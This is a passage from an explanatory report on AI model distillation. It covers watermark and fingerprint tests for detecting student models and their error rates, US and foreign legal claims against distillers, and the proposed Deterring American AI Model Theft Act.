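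Developers can also combine payment and network records with the text of users' questions. In one of Khilar's experiments, a developer that already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts found nearly all of the rest by comparing the known accounts' questions with everyone else's. The experiment assumed that the developer knew how many accounts it was looking for.

### Watermarks that pass to the student

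Testing a finished model for distillation is easier if the developer of the original model watermarked that model's answers in advance. A common kind of watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a "green" list from the vocabulary, say a quarter of all tokens. The model then slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can count the green tokens.

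*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test for copying. It found that a student trained on watermarked text also comes to favour green tokens, though more weakly. Suppose a suspect writes 1,000 tokens and 270 are green, where chance predicts 250. An unrelated model would produce at least that many about 8% of the time, a probability called the p-value. If the suspect writes 10,000 tokens and 2,700 are green, the p-value falls to a few in a million.

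The calculation is valid only if each token is independent evidence. Models repeat text, so Sander and colleagues scored each combination of a token and the tokens before it only once, and left out combinations that the suspect model could have copied from the prompt. Without these precautions, the test gave an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ for models that had not been trained on watermarked text, which could lead an examiner to accuse an innocent company with apparent certainty.

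The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers from another Llama model, and varied how many of them carried the watermark. The table shows how small a share the tests could detect:

| | Developer has logs of the answers it sent the suspect | Developer has no such logs |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect's weights are public** | 1% of the data (p below $10^{-30}$) | 5% (p below $10^{-5}$) |
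| **Suspect is available only through an API** | 1% (p below $10^{-10}$) | About 10% (p below $10^{-5}$) |

Open weights help detection because the examiner can feed watermarked text into the suspect model and read its predictions at every position, instead of waiting for it to generate similar text.

The API test was fragile. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on 1,200 student models of up to 8.2 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected 29% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and about 1% when it depended on three.

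Their replacement compares the real key with 999 decoys. The teacher answers the same questions under each of the 1,000 keys. The examiner then calculates how training on each set of answers would change a small reference model, and does the same for the suspect's answers. If the real key's change is closer to the suspect's than any decoy's is, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The test caught 79% of students with the simpler watermark and 45% with the more complex one.

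The new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training data carried the watermark. It detected students trained on mathematics when the examiner asked competition mathematics questions, but almost never when the questions were about code or general conversation. Further training on unmarked reasoning data also made it fail. With the simpler watermark, a test on the open weights still detected 82% of the students that had this further training, at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the examiner needed the exact answers the student had trained on.

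Chang and colleagues write that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, before the watermarking began, so the watermark can't show whether Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

### Stronger marks and visible habits

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose the marked tokens with a student in mind. Their method adapts antidistillation sampling, but aims to make a student detectable instead of worse. A small stand-in model estimates which green tokens a student would learn most readily. If the stand-in gives token $t$ the probability $q_t$, and the green tokens have a combined probability of $L$, the teacher's score for that token changes in proportion to

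$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(g_t - L)$$

where $g_t$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest. Suppose the options are "so" (0.70), "thus" (0.28) and "however" (0.02), and the last two are green, so that $L$ is 0.30. An ordinary watermark would raise both green words equally, including the unlikely "however", which might not make sense. The fingerprint adds 0.196 for "thus", only 0.014 for "however", and subtracts 0.21 for "so".

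To test a suspect model, the examiner has it continue $n$ different pieces of text by one token each and measures the share $g$ of green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a cautious upper limit on the p-value is $e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$. If 52% of 10,000 tokens are green, the limit is $e^{-8}$, or about 1 in 3,000.

In the most realistic setting, the student had 3 billion parameters, came from a different family than the stand-in, and was available only through its answers. The fingerprint identified 55% of 100 students without flagging any of 100 unmarked ones, while an ordinary watermark identified 24%. But at that fingerprint strength, the teacher solved only 67% of grade-school math problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting. Few developers would accept that loss for every customer. A developer could fingerprint only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, but then a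 smaller share of the student's data would carry the mark, which would weaken the test.

A watermark can also be a visible habit. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to end its answers with a follow-up question about the user's situation, which it did 91% of the time. They then trained 63 student models of about 1 billion parameters, some on these answers and others on unmarked or differently marked ones. Another model judged how often each student showed the habit. Students trained on the marked answers asked such questions in 81%, 74% or 41% of their answers, depending on the model family, compared with less than 2% for students trained on unmarked answers. When only a fifth of the training answers had the question, the rate was still 16% to 32%.

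These percentages measure how often the models asked questions, not how often an accusation of distillation would be correct. Many commercial assistants already end with a question, so the habit alone would be weak evidence against one of them. A distiller could also notice the habit and edit it out, which the researchers didn't test. An unusual trigger and response would be harder to explain as coincidence. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* describes a rewriting method that can plant such a pair in the teacher's reasoning, and reports essentially no false alarms.

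### Testing a model without a watermark

Most of the accusations since 2025 concern answers that, as far as is publicly known, had no watermark. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a preliminary study, try to identify such copying with shadow models, which are stand-ins that the examiner trains to learn what copying looks like. They trained 50 shadows on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions. For each question $i$, they measured how well a suspect predicted the teacher's reasoning and calculated

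$$\lambda_i = \log\frac{\text{likelihood of this score for a distilled shadow}}{\text{likelihood of this score for an independent shadow}}$$

The two groups' scores overlap heavily on a single question, but the sum of the $\lambda_i$ over 500 questions separated them completely. The examiner then counts how many independent shadows score at least as high as the suspect. If none of the 50 does, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. At that level, the test identified every distilled suspect. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the suspects 3 billion.

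Chen and Du assumed that the examiner had logs of the questions the suspect model's developer had sent and knew how the developer had trained the model. A real examiner might have the logs but would have to guess the training method. Training fifty shadows of a frontier model would also be very expensive. Because the independent shadows never learned from another model's reasoning, the study doesn't show whether the test could distinguish a student of Claude from a student of GPT.

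*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids shadow models by comparing a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. If training improved the suspect's predictions of one teacher's text much more than its predictions of other teachers' text, that teacher probably supplied the data. The method picked the right teacher out of ten for all seven publicly distilled models tested, including six that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Using only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, it got none right. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' raw reasoning, so outsiders lack those traces, but the companies could run the comparison privately.

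The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, also tested R1. OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ ranked near the top as possible teachers. The researchers call this result exploratory, and it warrants caution. They compared R1 with a much older and smaller DeepSeek model, so the result could reflect anything DeepSeek did between the two, including training on web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models. Comparing R1 with V3's base model, which DeepSeek also published, would isolate the effect of the later training. In addition, QwQ may have learned from o1, in which case the two would leave similar traces.

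### What the evidence could prove

A p-value of 0.001 means that a model with no connection to the watermark would produce such a result once in 1,000 tests. It doesn't mean that the suspect is guilty with 99.9% probability, because that probability also depends on how many suspects are innocent. The same is true of accounts, but the numbers are more favourable for models. Suppose 20 of 200 rival models are copies, and a test flags 45% of copies and 0.1% of innocent models. It would flag nine copies and, on average, 0.18 innocent models, so about 98% of the flagged models would be copies.

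This works only if the accuser doesn't keep testing until something turns up. Running 50 independent tests on an innocent model at the 1% level gives about a 39% chance of at least one false positive. For a court, the developer would ideally deposit its key with a neutral expert before the suspect model came out. The expert would then choose the questions and run one agreed test on both the suspect model and unrelated models. The choice of comparison models matters. When Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list of candidates and used a threshold set on students of other teachers, their method named a wrong teacher for 5 of 19 students.

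Nobody has shown that these error rates hold for frontier models. The largest student in the watermark experiments had 13 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Those students also typically learned from one teacher in a single round of fine-tuning. If a company mixed answers from four teachers equally, each teacher's watermark would cover 25% of the data. The test by Chang and colleagues failed when the watermark covered 10% of the data and caught more than 90% of students when it covered 75%. A negative result would therefore be weak evidence that a company had not distilled a model.

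A positive result would show that the suspect model had trained on the teacher's text, but not whether its developer had collected that text itself, found it on the web or bought it from a reseller. If the test can detect the watermark only when well over 10% of the fine-tuning data carries it, a few stray web pages are an unlikely explanation, but bought conversations could easily reach that share. The teacher's developer could help trace the source by watermarking answers to each suspected account with a different key. Finding one of those keys in a rival's model would connect the model to answers sent to that account, though splitting the data among many keys would make each one harder to find.

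A strong watermark result, together with account records linking the suspect's staff to the questions, could be persuasive in a civil case, where a claim usually has to be more likely true than not. Each is weaker alone, because the staff might have been evaluating the model and the watermark might have come from bought data. Neither would show how much the suspect's model had gained, which could matter for damages.

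Testing a finished model for distillation also requires access to it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with the watermark key and enough computing power can run the stronger tests on them without the companies' permission. When a company sells only API access, the examiner has to rely on the model's answers, and the company can change or withdraw the model before the test is finished. Better watermarks would therefore give companies that distill without permission another reason to keep their weights private.

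## Whether existing law forbids it

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). American developers also call unauthorized distillation intellectual property theft, Johnson reports. These are different legal claims, and no American court appears to have ruled on either in a distillation case.

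Suppose a California developer catches a Shanghai company distilling its model and closes the company's accounts. The Shanghai company's employees then open 500 new accounts under false names, pay for two million exchanges and train a rival model on the answers. The company also buys a million recorded conversations from a reseller. The developer can prove all of this and sues in federal court in San Francisco.

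Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think most of a developer's claims would be hard to win. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they argue that developers own very little of what they are trying to protect. Variant, an investment firm, builds on their work in *License to Distill* but is more optimistic about claims against people who got access by deception. Variant sees distillation as a check on the largest AI companies, so it has an interest in the practice staying legal.

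### The promise not to train a competitor

To win on contract, the developer must show that a contract existed, that it kept its own side, that the company broke the contract and that the breach caused damage. The rule itself is clear enough. A court would apply the version that the employees accepted, and developers revise their terms often, so the table gives a date for each:

| Terms | What customers may not do | Who owns the answers |
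|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | The customer gets whatever rights OpenAI has |
| Anthropic, commercial terms, June 2025 | Use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | The customer gets whatever rights Anthropic has |
| Google Gemini API, May 2024 | "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" | Google "won't claim ownership" |

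The employees were acting for the company when they opened their accounts and clicked to accept the terms. Courts routinely enforce agreements made this way, and using a false name doesn't release the employees from the agreement.

The million conversations from the reseller are harder to address under contract law, because a contract binds only the people who made it and the company accepted no terms to get them. The developer could sue the reseller for breach. It could also accuse the company of deliberately persuading the reseller to break its contract, but it would have to prove that the company knew about the terms. The same limit on contracts protects an American company that trains on a Chinese open-weight model, even if that model was trained on Claude's outputs.

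Damages are hard to prove even for the false accounts. At 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, the company paid the developer about $60,000. The developer's real loss is the customers who later moved to the rival model. It would have to show that they moved because of what the rival model learned from the developer's answers, not because of price or the rival's own engineering, and nobody has found a reliable way to separate these causes.

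The distiller could also argue that the promise not to compete illegally restrains competition. Henderson and Lemley think courts should be suspicious of a seller that forbids all its customers to compete with it. In 2024, a federal court let *Crowder v. LinkedIn* proceed on the allegation that LinkedIn gave API access only to firms that promised not to build competing products. But the distiller would have to show harm to competition in the whole market, which may be difficult while several developers sell similar models.

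### Can copyright law cancel the contract?

Federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts," state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Most courts apply this rule even to material that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts, because Congress meant people to be free to copy it. Contract law is state law, so a company sued for breaking a contractual ban on training would argue that the ban is really a ban on copying and is therefore preempted.

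Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence packed with a commercial database, reasoning that copyright applies to everyone but a contract applies only to those who agree to it. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms, but it didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court ruled that copyright law overrode the contract claim.

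Henderson and Lemley consider *Genius* "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation. This seems too strong, because Genius published its lyrics on free web pages, whereas a distiller opens an account, accepts the terms and pays. Courts are less willing to override a contract that includes a promise to pay. However, the Shanghai company did pay, and the promise it broke was about what it would do with the text.

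A 2024 ruling from San Francisco is more worrying for the developer. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling them. Judge William Alsup held that even a valid contract claim fails if it conflicts with the purposes of copyright law. X's users owned their posts, but X was using its standard terms to stop others from copying them, which Alsup thought would create a private copyright system. A developer that gives customers the rights to the model's answers but restricts how they use them is in a similar position.

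Alsup did distinguish contracts negotiated between sophisticated businesses, and the parties settled in June 2025 before any appeal. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a case over a negotiated contract. Fastcase, a legal data supplier, accuses the software company Alexi of using licensed data to train a competing research tool. Alexi denies any breach. A negotiated licence identifies the other party and the permitted use, but a covert distiller is unlikely to sign one.

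The most recent major ruling would help the developer, although it went against Anthropic. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for scraping its site to train Claude, alleging breach of contract and four other violations of state law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) quotes Anthropic's argument that several of the claims weren't "qualitatively different from rights protected by copyright". On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson rejected that argument and sent the case back to state court. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026), she found that Reddit's user agreement imposed obligations that copyright law does not.

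Thompson also let Reddit keep its claim for unjust enrichment, which is a benefit unfairly gained at someone else's expense. Reddit had accused Anthropic of getting past technical safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance. A similar claim by authors against Meta failed in 2023 because it alleged only copying. Our developer should therefore emphasise the false names and the ban evasion.

Her decision settled only which court would hear the case, and Anthropic has raised preemption again in state court. If Anthropic sued a distiller, it could cite the ruling it lost, and the distiller could quote Anthropic's own arguments in response. Courts generally stop a party from reversing its position only if the earlier position won, so the reversal would mainly hurt Anthropic's credibility.

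### Who owns machine-written answers

A copyright claim would avoid the reseller problem, because copyright binds even people who never agreed to a contract. The developer would have to prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the company copied protected expression. It would probably fail to prove ownership.

American copyright requires a human author. Under the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance, a person who only writes a prompt usually isn't the author of the output, because the machine determines how the instructions are carried out. If a prompt is creative enough to deserve protection, the rights belong to the customer who wrote it, in this case the Shanghai company. Variant cites Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who disagree with the guidance and argue that people who train or instruct a machine are often involved enough to count as authors. But even if the developer were the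 author, its terms probably transferred the rights to the customer. Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms made this transfer conditional on obeying the rules, but that condition would help Anthropic only if it had rights to transfer.

The developer might claim copyright in the weights instead. The company never saw the weights, so the developer would have to argue that the answers derive from them as a film derives from a novel. Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights qualify for copyright, since an automated process sets them and they work more like a machine than a piece of writing. The developer could also claim copyright in its selection of training data, but it owns little of that data and the answers don't reveal how the developer arranged it.

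If the developer did own a copyright, the distilling company would claim fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a court rejected that defence for a startup that had copied a legal publisher's summaries to train a competing search tool. Those summaries had human authors, though, and the case was still on appeal in the summer of 2026. The developer would also be arguing against a defence it probably needs in lawsuits over its own training data.

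The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids breaking a technical lock on a copyrighted work. Extracting Claude's encrypted reasoning seems to break such a lock, but a machine wrote that reasoning too, so copyright may not protect it. Courts also disagree about what counts as breaking a lock. Ticketmaster won an early ruling against a company whose bots got past its CAPTCHA tests, but another court found no violation when a competitor used somebody else's password.

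### Can a public answer reveal a secret?

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The developer must also show that the company acquired or used the information by "improper means", which the statute defines to include misrepresentation. The false accounts fit that definition well. The definition excludes reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works, and a customer who bought answers honestly and studied them could rely on that exclusion.

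Identifying the trade secret is harder. The weights are secret, but the company never obtained them. The developer sold the answers to anyone who paid, without asking customers to keep them confidential. The developer could argue that millions of answers together reveal a secret that no single answer does. An appeals court accepted a related argument in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), where the defendants had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that the database could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, and that taking so much of it by bot could be improper.

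The comparison is limited because the bot rebuilt a large part of Compulife's existing database, while a model writes its answers on request and a student model trained on them ends up with different weights. No court has held that answers can be treated as the secrets of the model that wrote them, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls this a "novel question".

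Hidden reasoning seems a better candidate for trade secret protection. Developers encrypt it and withhold it from every customer, so they have clearly tried to keep it secret. If the company used deceptive prompts to extract the original reasoning traces, the developer could identify both the secret and the deception. The developer would have a weaker case if the company had prompted the model to explain finished answers, because the model would have generated those explanations for the customer.

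A pending case, *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, may clarify some of this. In the suit, filed in Massachusetts in 2025, a medical AI company alleges that a competitor used false healthcare credentials to extract its system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. The company can show a judge the written prompts, so its claim is easier to define than one about a model's abilities.

### Banned users and the law against hacking

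The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it illegal to access a computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access". It is mainly a criminal law, but victims can sue under it. Companies once used it against people who merely broke a website's terms.

The Supreme Court ended most of that with *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. This broke his department's rules, but he was entitled to use the database, so the court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. A customer in good standing who trains a model on the API's answers is in much the same position.

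In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the data company hiQ kept scraping public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. An appeals court found in 2022 that this probably wasn't access without authorization, since anyone could view the profiles without an account. LinkedIn later won on a contract claim, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

An API differs from those profiles because only account holders can use it. Variant notes that courts have accepted claims against users who lost access to a service with a login and came back through fake accounts. The ban therefore matters more than the training:

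| How a company got the answers | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|
| Its own account, in good standing | No violation, even if it broke the training rule |
| New accounts under false names after a ban | Probably without authorization |
| An account with a false location, where the developer doesn't sell to its country | Unclear |
| A stolen password or API key | Without authorization |
| Recorded conversations from a reseller | Probably no violation, since it didn't access the developer's computers |

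The third case is unclear because *Van Buren* left open whether a written rule can deny authorization or only a technical barrier can. A company that disguises its network address to get past a block has a weaker defence than one that only gives a false country on a form. Henderson and Lemley think it is a stretch to call it hacking when someone words a request so that the model outputs something normally withheld.

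Our Shanghai company's false accounts fall under the second row, but the developer must also prove at least $5,000 of "loss". Investigating the accounts could easily cost that much. Some courts count this cost, while others require harm to the computers themselves. If the developer wins, it might recover the cost of the investigation but get no compensation for the answers. Trespass to chattels, an older claim for interfering with someone's property, has a similar weakness. In California it requires damage to the servers or their use, and ordinary paid requests may not meet that test because they use capacity the developer meant to sell.

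### European and Chinese law

The contract claim might be easier in the European Union. The EU's highest court held in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) that a company can restrict the use of a database by contract even when no copyright or special database right protects it. EU trade secret law allows people to study a product they obtained lawfully, but a valid contract can limit that freedom. The EU's database right probably wouldn't help, because it protects investment in collecting existing material, and a model creates its answers.

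Chinese courts have been more willing than American ones to recognise copyright in machine-made work. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated image, but treated the person who wrote the prompts as the author. By that reasoning, a distiller might own the answers it requested. China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, may be more useful to a developer. It forbids businesses from obtaining a competitor's data through fraud or by evading technical controls, which could cover the use of false accounts. An American developer suing under this law would be asking a Chinese court to protect a service that the developer refuses to sell in China.

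### Why nobody has sued

As of early December 2026, no American developer appears to have sued over distillation, probably because a judgment would be worth little. The evidence of deception is clearest against companies that are mostly in China, and Variant expects that American developers could win in court but rarely collect. Just Security thinks the CFAA might suit the use of fraudulent credentials better than trade secret law does, but says criminal indictments of people in China would also be hard to enforce.

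Distance can't be the whole explanation, however. AI Law Wiki lists *Disney v. MiniMax*, a copyright case that Hollywood studios brought in California against one of the companies Anthropic accused. The studios own their characters, so they have a much stronger copyright claim than Anthropic would have over Claude's answers. xAI is an even better test because it is American. OpenAI was already fighting Musk in court when he partly admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, yet OpenAI doesn't appear to have sued xAI over the distillation.

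AI developers could also sue resellers within reach of American courts. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a Manhattan judge allowed most of Reddit's suit against SerpApi to proceed. Reddit accuses SerpApi of scraping posts to sell to the AI company Perplexity. The ruling shows that a website can sue a middleman, though it doesn't establish that SerpApi did anything illegal.

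Suing a distiller also carries risks for the developer, whether it wins or loses. Henderson and Lemley point out that AI companies depend on scraping, so they benefit when courts refuse to enforce website terms. If OpenAI won a suit to enforce its own terms, the ruling could help websites that sue OpenAI. If a developer lost, competitors would learn that they could ignore the ban on training. A lawsuit would probably also force the developer to hand over account records and explain how it detects distillers, which Anthropic has avoided doing in public.

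Some developers may still sue. California generally allows four years to sue over a written contract, so they have years left to bring contract claims over the 2026 campaigns. The CFAA allows only two years from the act or the discovery of the damage, and that period may already have expired for the activity that Microsoft noticed in autumn 2024.

Developers can close accounts without going to court, and they have asked the US government for further help. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, considers the CFAA and the Defend Trade Secrets Act probably too weak against coordinated campaigns with state links. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reported in June that Anthropic was seeking the government's help against Alibaba, but that existing export controls did not cover distillation.

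## The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main proposal in Congress would have the government punish foreign distillers instead of leaving developers to sue them. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, in the House on 15 April 2026, with John Moolenaar as cosponsor. The bill would require officials to investigate foreign distillers, publish their names and vote on whether to restrict exports to some of them. The President could also freeze their property in the United States.

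### Who could be accused

The bill calls unauthorized distillation a "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to build or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use false or unauthorized credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid training other models on the answers

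A customer could meet the last condition without deceiving anyone. Investigators could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, timing, coordination and focus on particular skills, and from how well they match another model's development schedule.

China and Russia are "countries of concern" under the bill, but it also covers people and companies anywhere else abroad who carry out an attack. On a plain reading, it would apply as follows:

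| Conduct | Could the government act under the bill? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company distills Claude through false accounts | Yes |
| A French company uses its own account to train a rival to Claude, against Anthropic's terms | Yes |
| An American company does the same | No, because the penalties apply only to foreigners |
| A Chinese company trains on an American open-weight model | No, because the bill protects only closed models |
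| A Chinese company buys recorded conversations from a reseller | Probably not, because it sent no queries |
| An intruder copies a model's weights | Probably not, for the same reason |

The last row is odd because the bill's opening statement lists weights among the things that extraction attacks acquire. A 2026 Senate text published on GovInfo is clearer, since it defines unauthorized access to AI to include both copying weights and some kinds of "systematic querying or automated extraction".

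The bill covers resellers more broadly than distillers. A foreign business becomes a "fraudulent account network provider" if it knowingly sells accounts that get around a developer's location rules for anyone in a country of concern. Its customers don't have to be distilling, so a reseller that served only students in China would qualify. The bill exempts services that merely disguise a user's location to protect free expression.

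### Deadlines and penalties

Huizenga offered a revised text in June, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It kept the definition of an attack but moved several tasks from the State Department to the Commerce Department:

| Deadline after enactment | Task | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Identify distillers and account sellers | State (Commerce in the June text) |
| 210 days | Report to Congress and publish advice on defences | Commerce |
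| 210 days | Vote on adding companies to the Entity List | A committee of several departments |
| None | Publish the "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" | State (Commerce in the June text) |
| None | Freeze property, if the President chooses | The President |

The public list would name people and companies that had carried out or directed an attack in the past year, and it could stay online for up to five years. Being listed would not by itself carry a penalty.

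The Entity List is an existing Commerce Department list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The bill requires the committee to vote on adding distillers to the list, but doesn't require it to add any. The vote covers only attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete, so nothing DeepSeek or Moonshot allegedly did before then would count. If officials took the full 180 days for the assessment, they would have 30 days to detect a new attack, identify who was responsible and vote. The bill doesn't require a second vote, though the committee could still list either company under the powers it already has.

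The power to freeze property does cover attacks that have already happened. The President could block all dealings in American property owned by a distiller or account seller under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. That law normally requires the President to declare a national emergency first, and the bill doesn't waive the requirement. An American who wilfully paid a blocked company could face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

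The bill therefore adds little to what the government can already do to a company. It would mainly require officials to investigate, publish names and hold a vote, which they can currently put off indefinitely.

### Whether it is in the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, a week after its introduction. The committee amended the bill before approving it, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial tracker. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* reports that the committee also passed other export measures alongside it, including the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. O'Brien quotes Huizenga calling extraction attacks "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion".

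Huizenga wrote the June text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 (House Rules Committee, *H.R. 8800*, 2026). Congress passes a version of this defence bill every year, so members often try to attach other proposals to it.

This attempt seems to have failed in the House. The House Rules Committee allowed only amendments it had selected in advance. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists more than 300 of them, and Huizenga's only entry concerns AUKUS, the defence pact with Australia and Britain. The model theft text is not among the listed amendments, though the list skips number 43. The House did adopt amendments on foreign spying against AI data centres and on insider threats at military AI contractors. The House Republican Conference announced on 23 July that the bill had passed, in *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's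 Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

The omission doesn't necessarily mean that members opposed the idea, because a chip-export amendment with 37 sponsors from both parties is missing from the same list. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes a move in July to put three China-related export controls into the defence bill. These appear to have been the MATCH Act and two bills about chips, not Huizenga's bill.

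Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. ASA, a trade association, expected no vote on a compromise until after the November elections, according to its bulletin *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. In early December Congress was still working on the final bill. The model theft text was not law and did not appear to be in the defence bill, but it could return because negotiators sometimes add provisions that neither chamber has passed.

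### Terms of service as a basis for sanctions

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that the bill's definition of a "model extraction attack" relies too heavily on developers' terms of service. A private company would decide what conduct the government could punish, and could change those rules at any time. If an American developer that now forbids customers to train competing models extended the ban to all models, a Canadian hospital that kept using answers from the developer's model to train a small program for sorting letters would be carrying out such an attack.

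Supporters reply that the bill exempts authorized training. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, says it separates lawful research from theft. But the developer also decides what to authorize, so the exemption wouldn't help the hospital. A better reply is that the penalties are optional and no official would want to sanction a hospital, but the hospital would still have to trust every future administration not to sanction it.

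Supporters mainly argue that existing remedies don't reach foreign companies, whereas the government can restrict exports without a Chinese court's help. This is a good reason to sanction companies that use false accounts from countries where a judgment is hard to enforce, but a weak one for covering a French customer that used its own name, because the developer can sue that customer for breach of contract. If the bill required deception as well as a breach of terms, it would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic and the US agencies describe but leave out most of the cases that worry critics.

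Critics also worry that the bill could hurt research. AI companies tolerate much academic distillation, but the bill exempts only training that follows the terms, falls within a permitted exception or has the owner's express authorization. Terms that forbid only competing models would still allow some academic distillation. It is less clear how the bill would apply if a professor in Toronto published a student model's weights and businesses started using it instead of the teacher. Developers could remove much of the doubt by adding a research exception to their terms.

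### Listing a company by mistake

Officials could also mistake an evaluation for an attack. If a Chinese developer ran programming benchmarks on Claude through several accounts shortly before releasing its own coding model, its activity could show every sign of an attack that the bill mentions. The developer would also have evaded Anthropic's ban on Chinese users, so only its purpose would be in doubt. The bill lets officials infer that purpose from the same signs.

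The bill sets no minimum number of queries and no standard of proof, and it gives companies no way to contest being on the public list. Officials couldn't publish a developer's confidential evidence without its permission, so the public might see little more than a company's name. The agencies could also make mistakes, as they did in their September advisory, which contained impossible dates.

A mistaken Entity List decision would be hard to undo. Under existing rules, a majority of the committee can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A company can ask for a review, but it would have to show that it did not train on answers it admits collecting.

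### Sanctions, shared warnings and guidance

Even without H.R. 8283, the government can sanction foreigners who commit significant theft of American trade secrets, under a law signed in January 2023. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation in July 2026. Whether a model's answers can be trade secrets is unsettled, and H.R. 8283 would avoid that question by defining the offence differently. Its definition would also give officials a consistent test, whereas sanctions announced during a trade dispute can look like a bargaining move.

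Developers could also warn one another. If Anthropic sent OpenAI the network addresses and prompt templates from a campaign, OpenAI could search its own records and decide for itself which accounts to close. But American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors not to deal with a customer, and a shared blacklist could look like one.

A blacklist could also multiply errors, because most flagged accounts may belong to honest customers. If three developers agreed to ban every account that any one of them flagged, a customer flagged by mistake would lose access to all three services.

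The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 included an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats, but its definition of a threat left out conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. The exemption therefore might not cover information about open distillation by a paying customer, though it might cover information about false accounts and stolen credentials. H.R. 8283 would create a confidential channel for developers to report attacks to the Commerce Department, but it has no antitrust exemption and doesn't require the department to warn other developers.

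A narrower bill appeared in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance on distillation and would bring companies together to work on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). H.R. 8283 also calls for published advice. Guidance carries little risk for researchers or wrongly suspected companies because it doesn't require accusing anyone. It would probably help smaller developers most, because Anthropic and OpenAI already know more about their own traffic than NIST does.

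### What a listing would change

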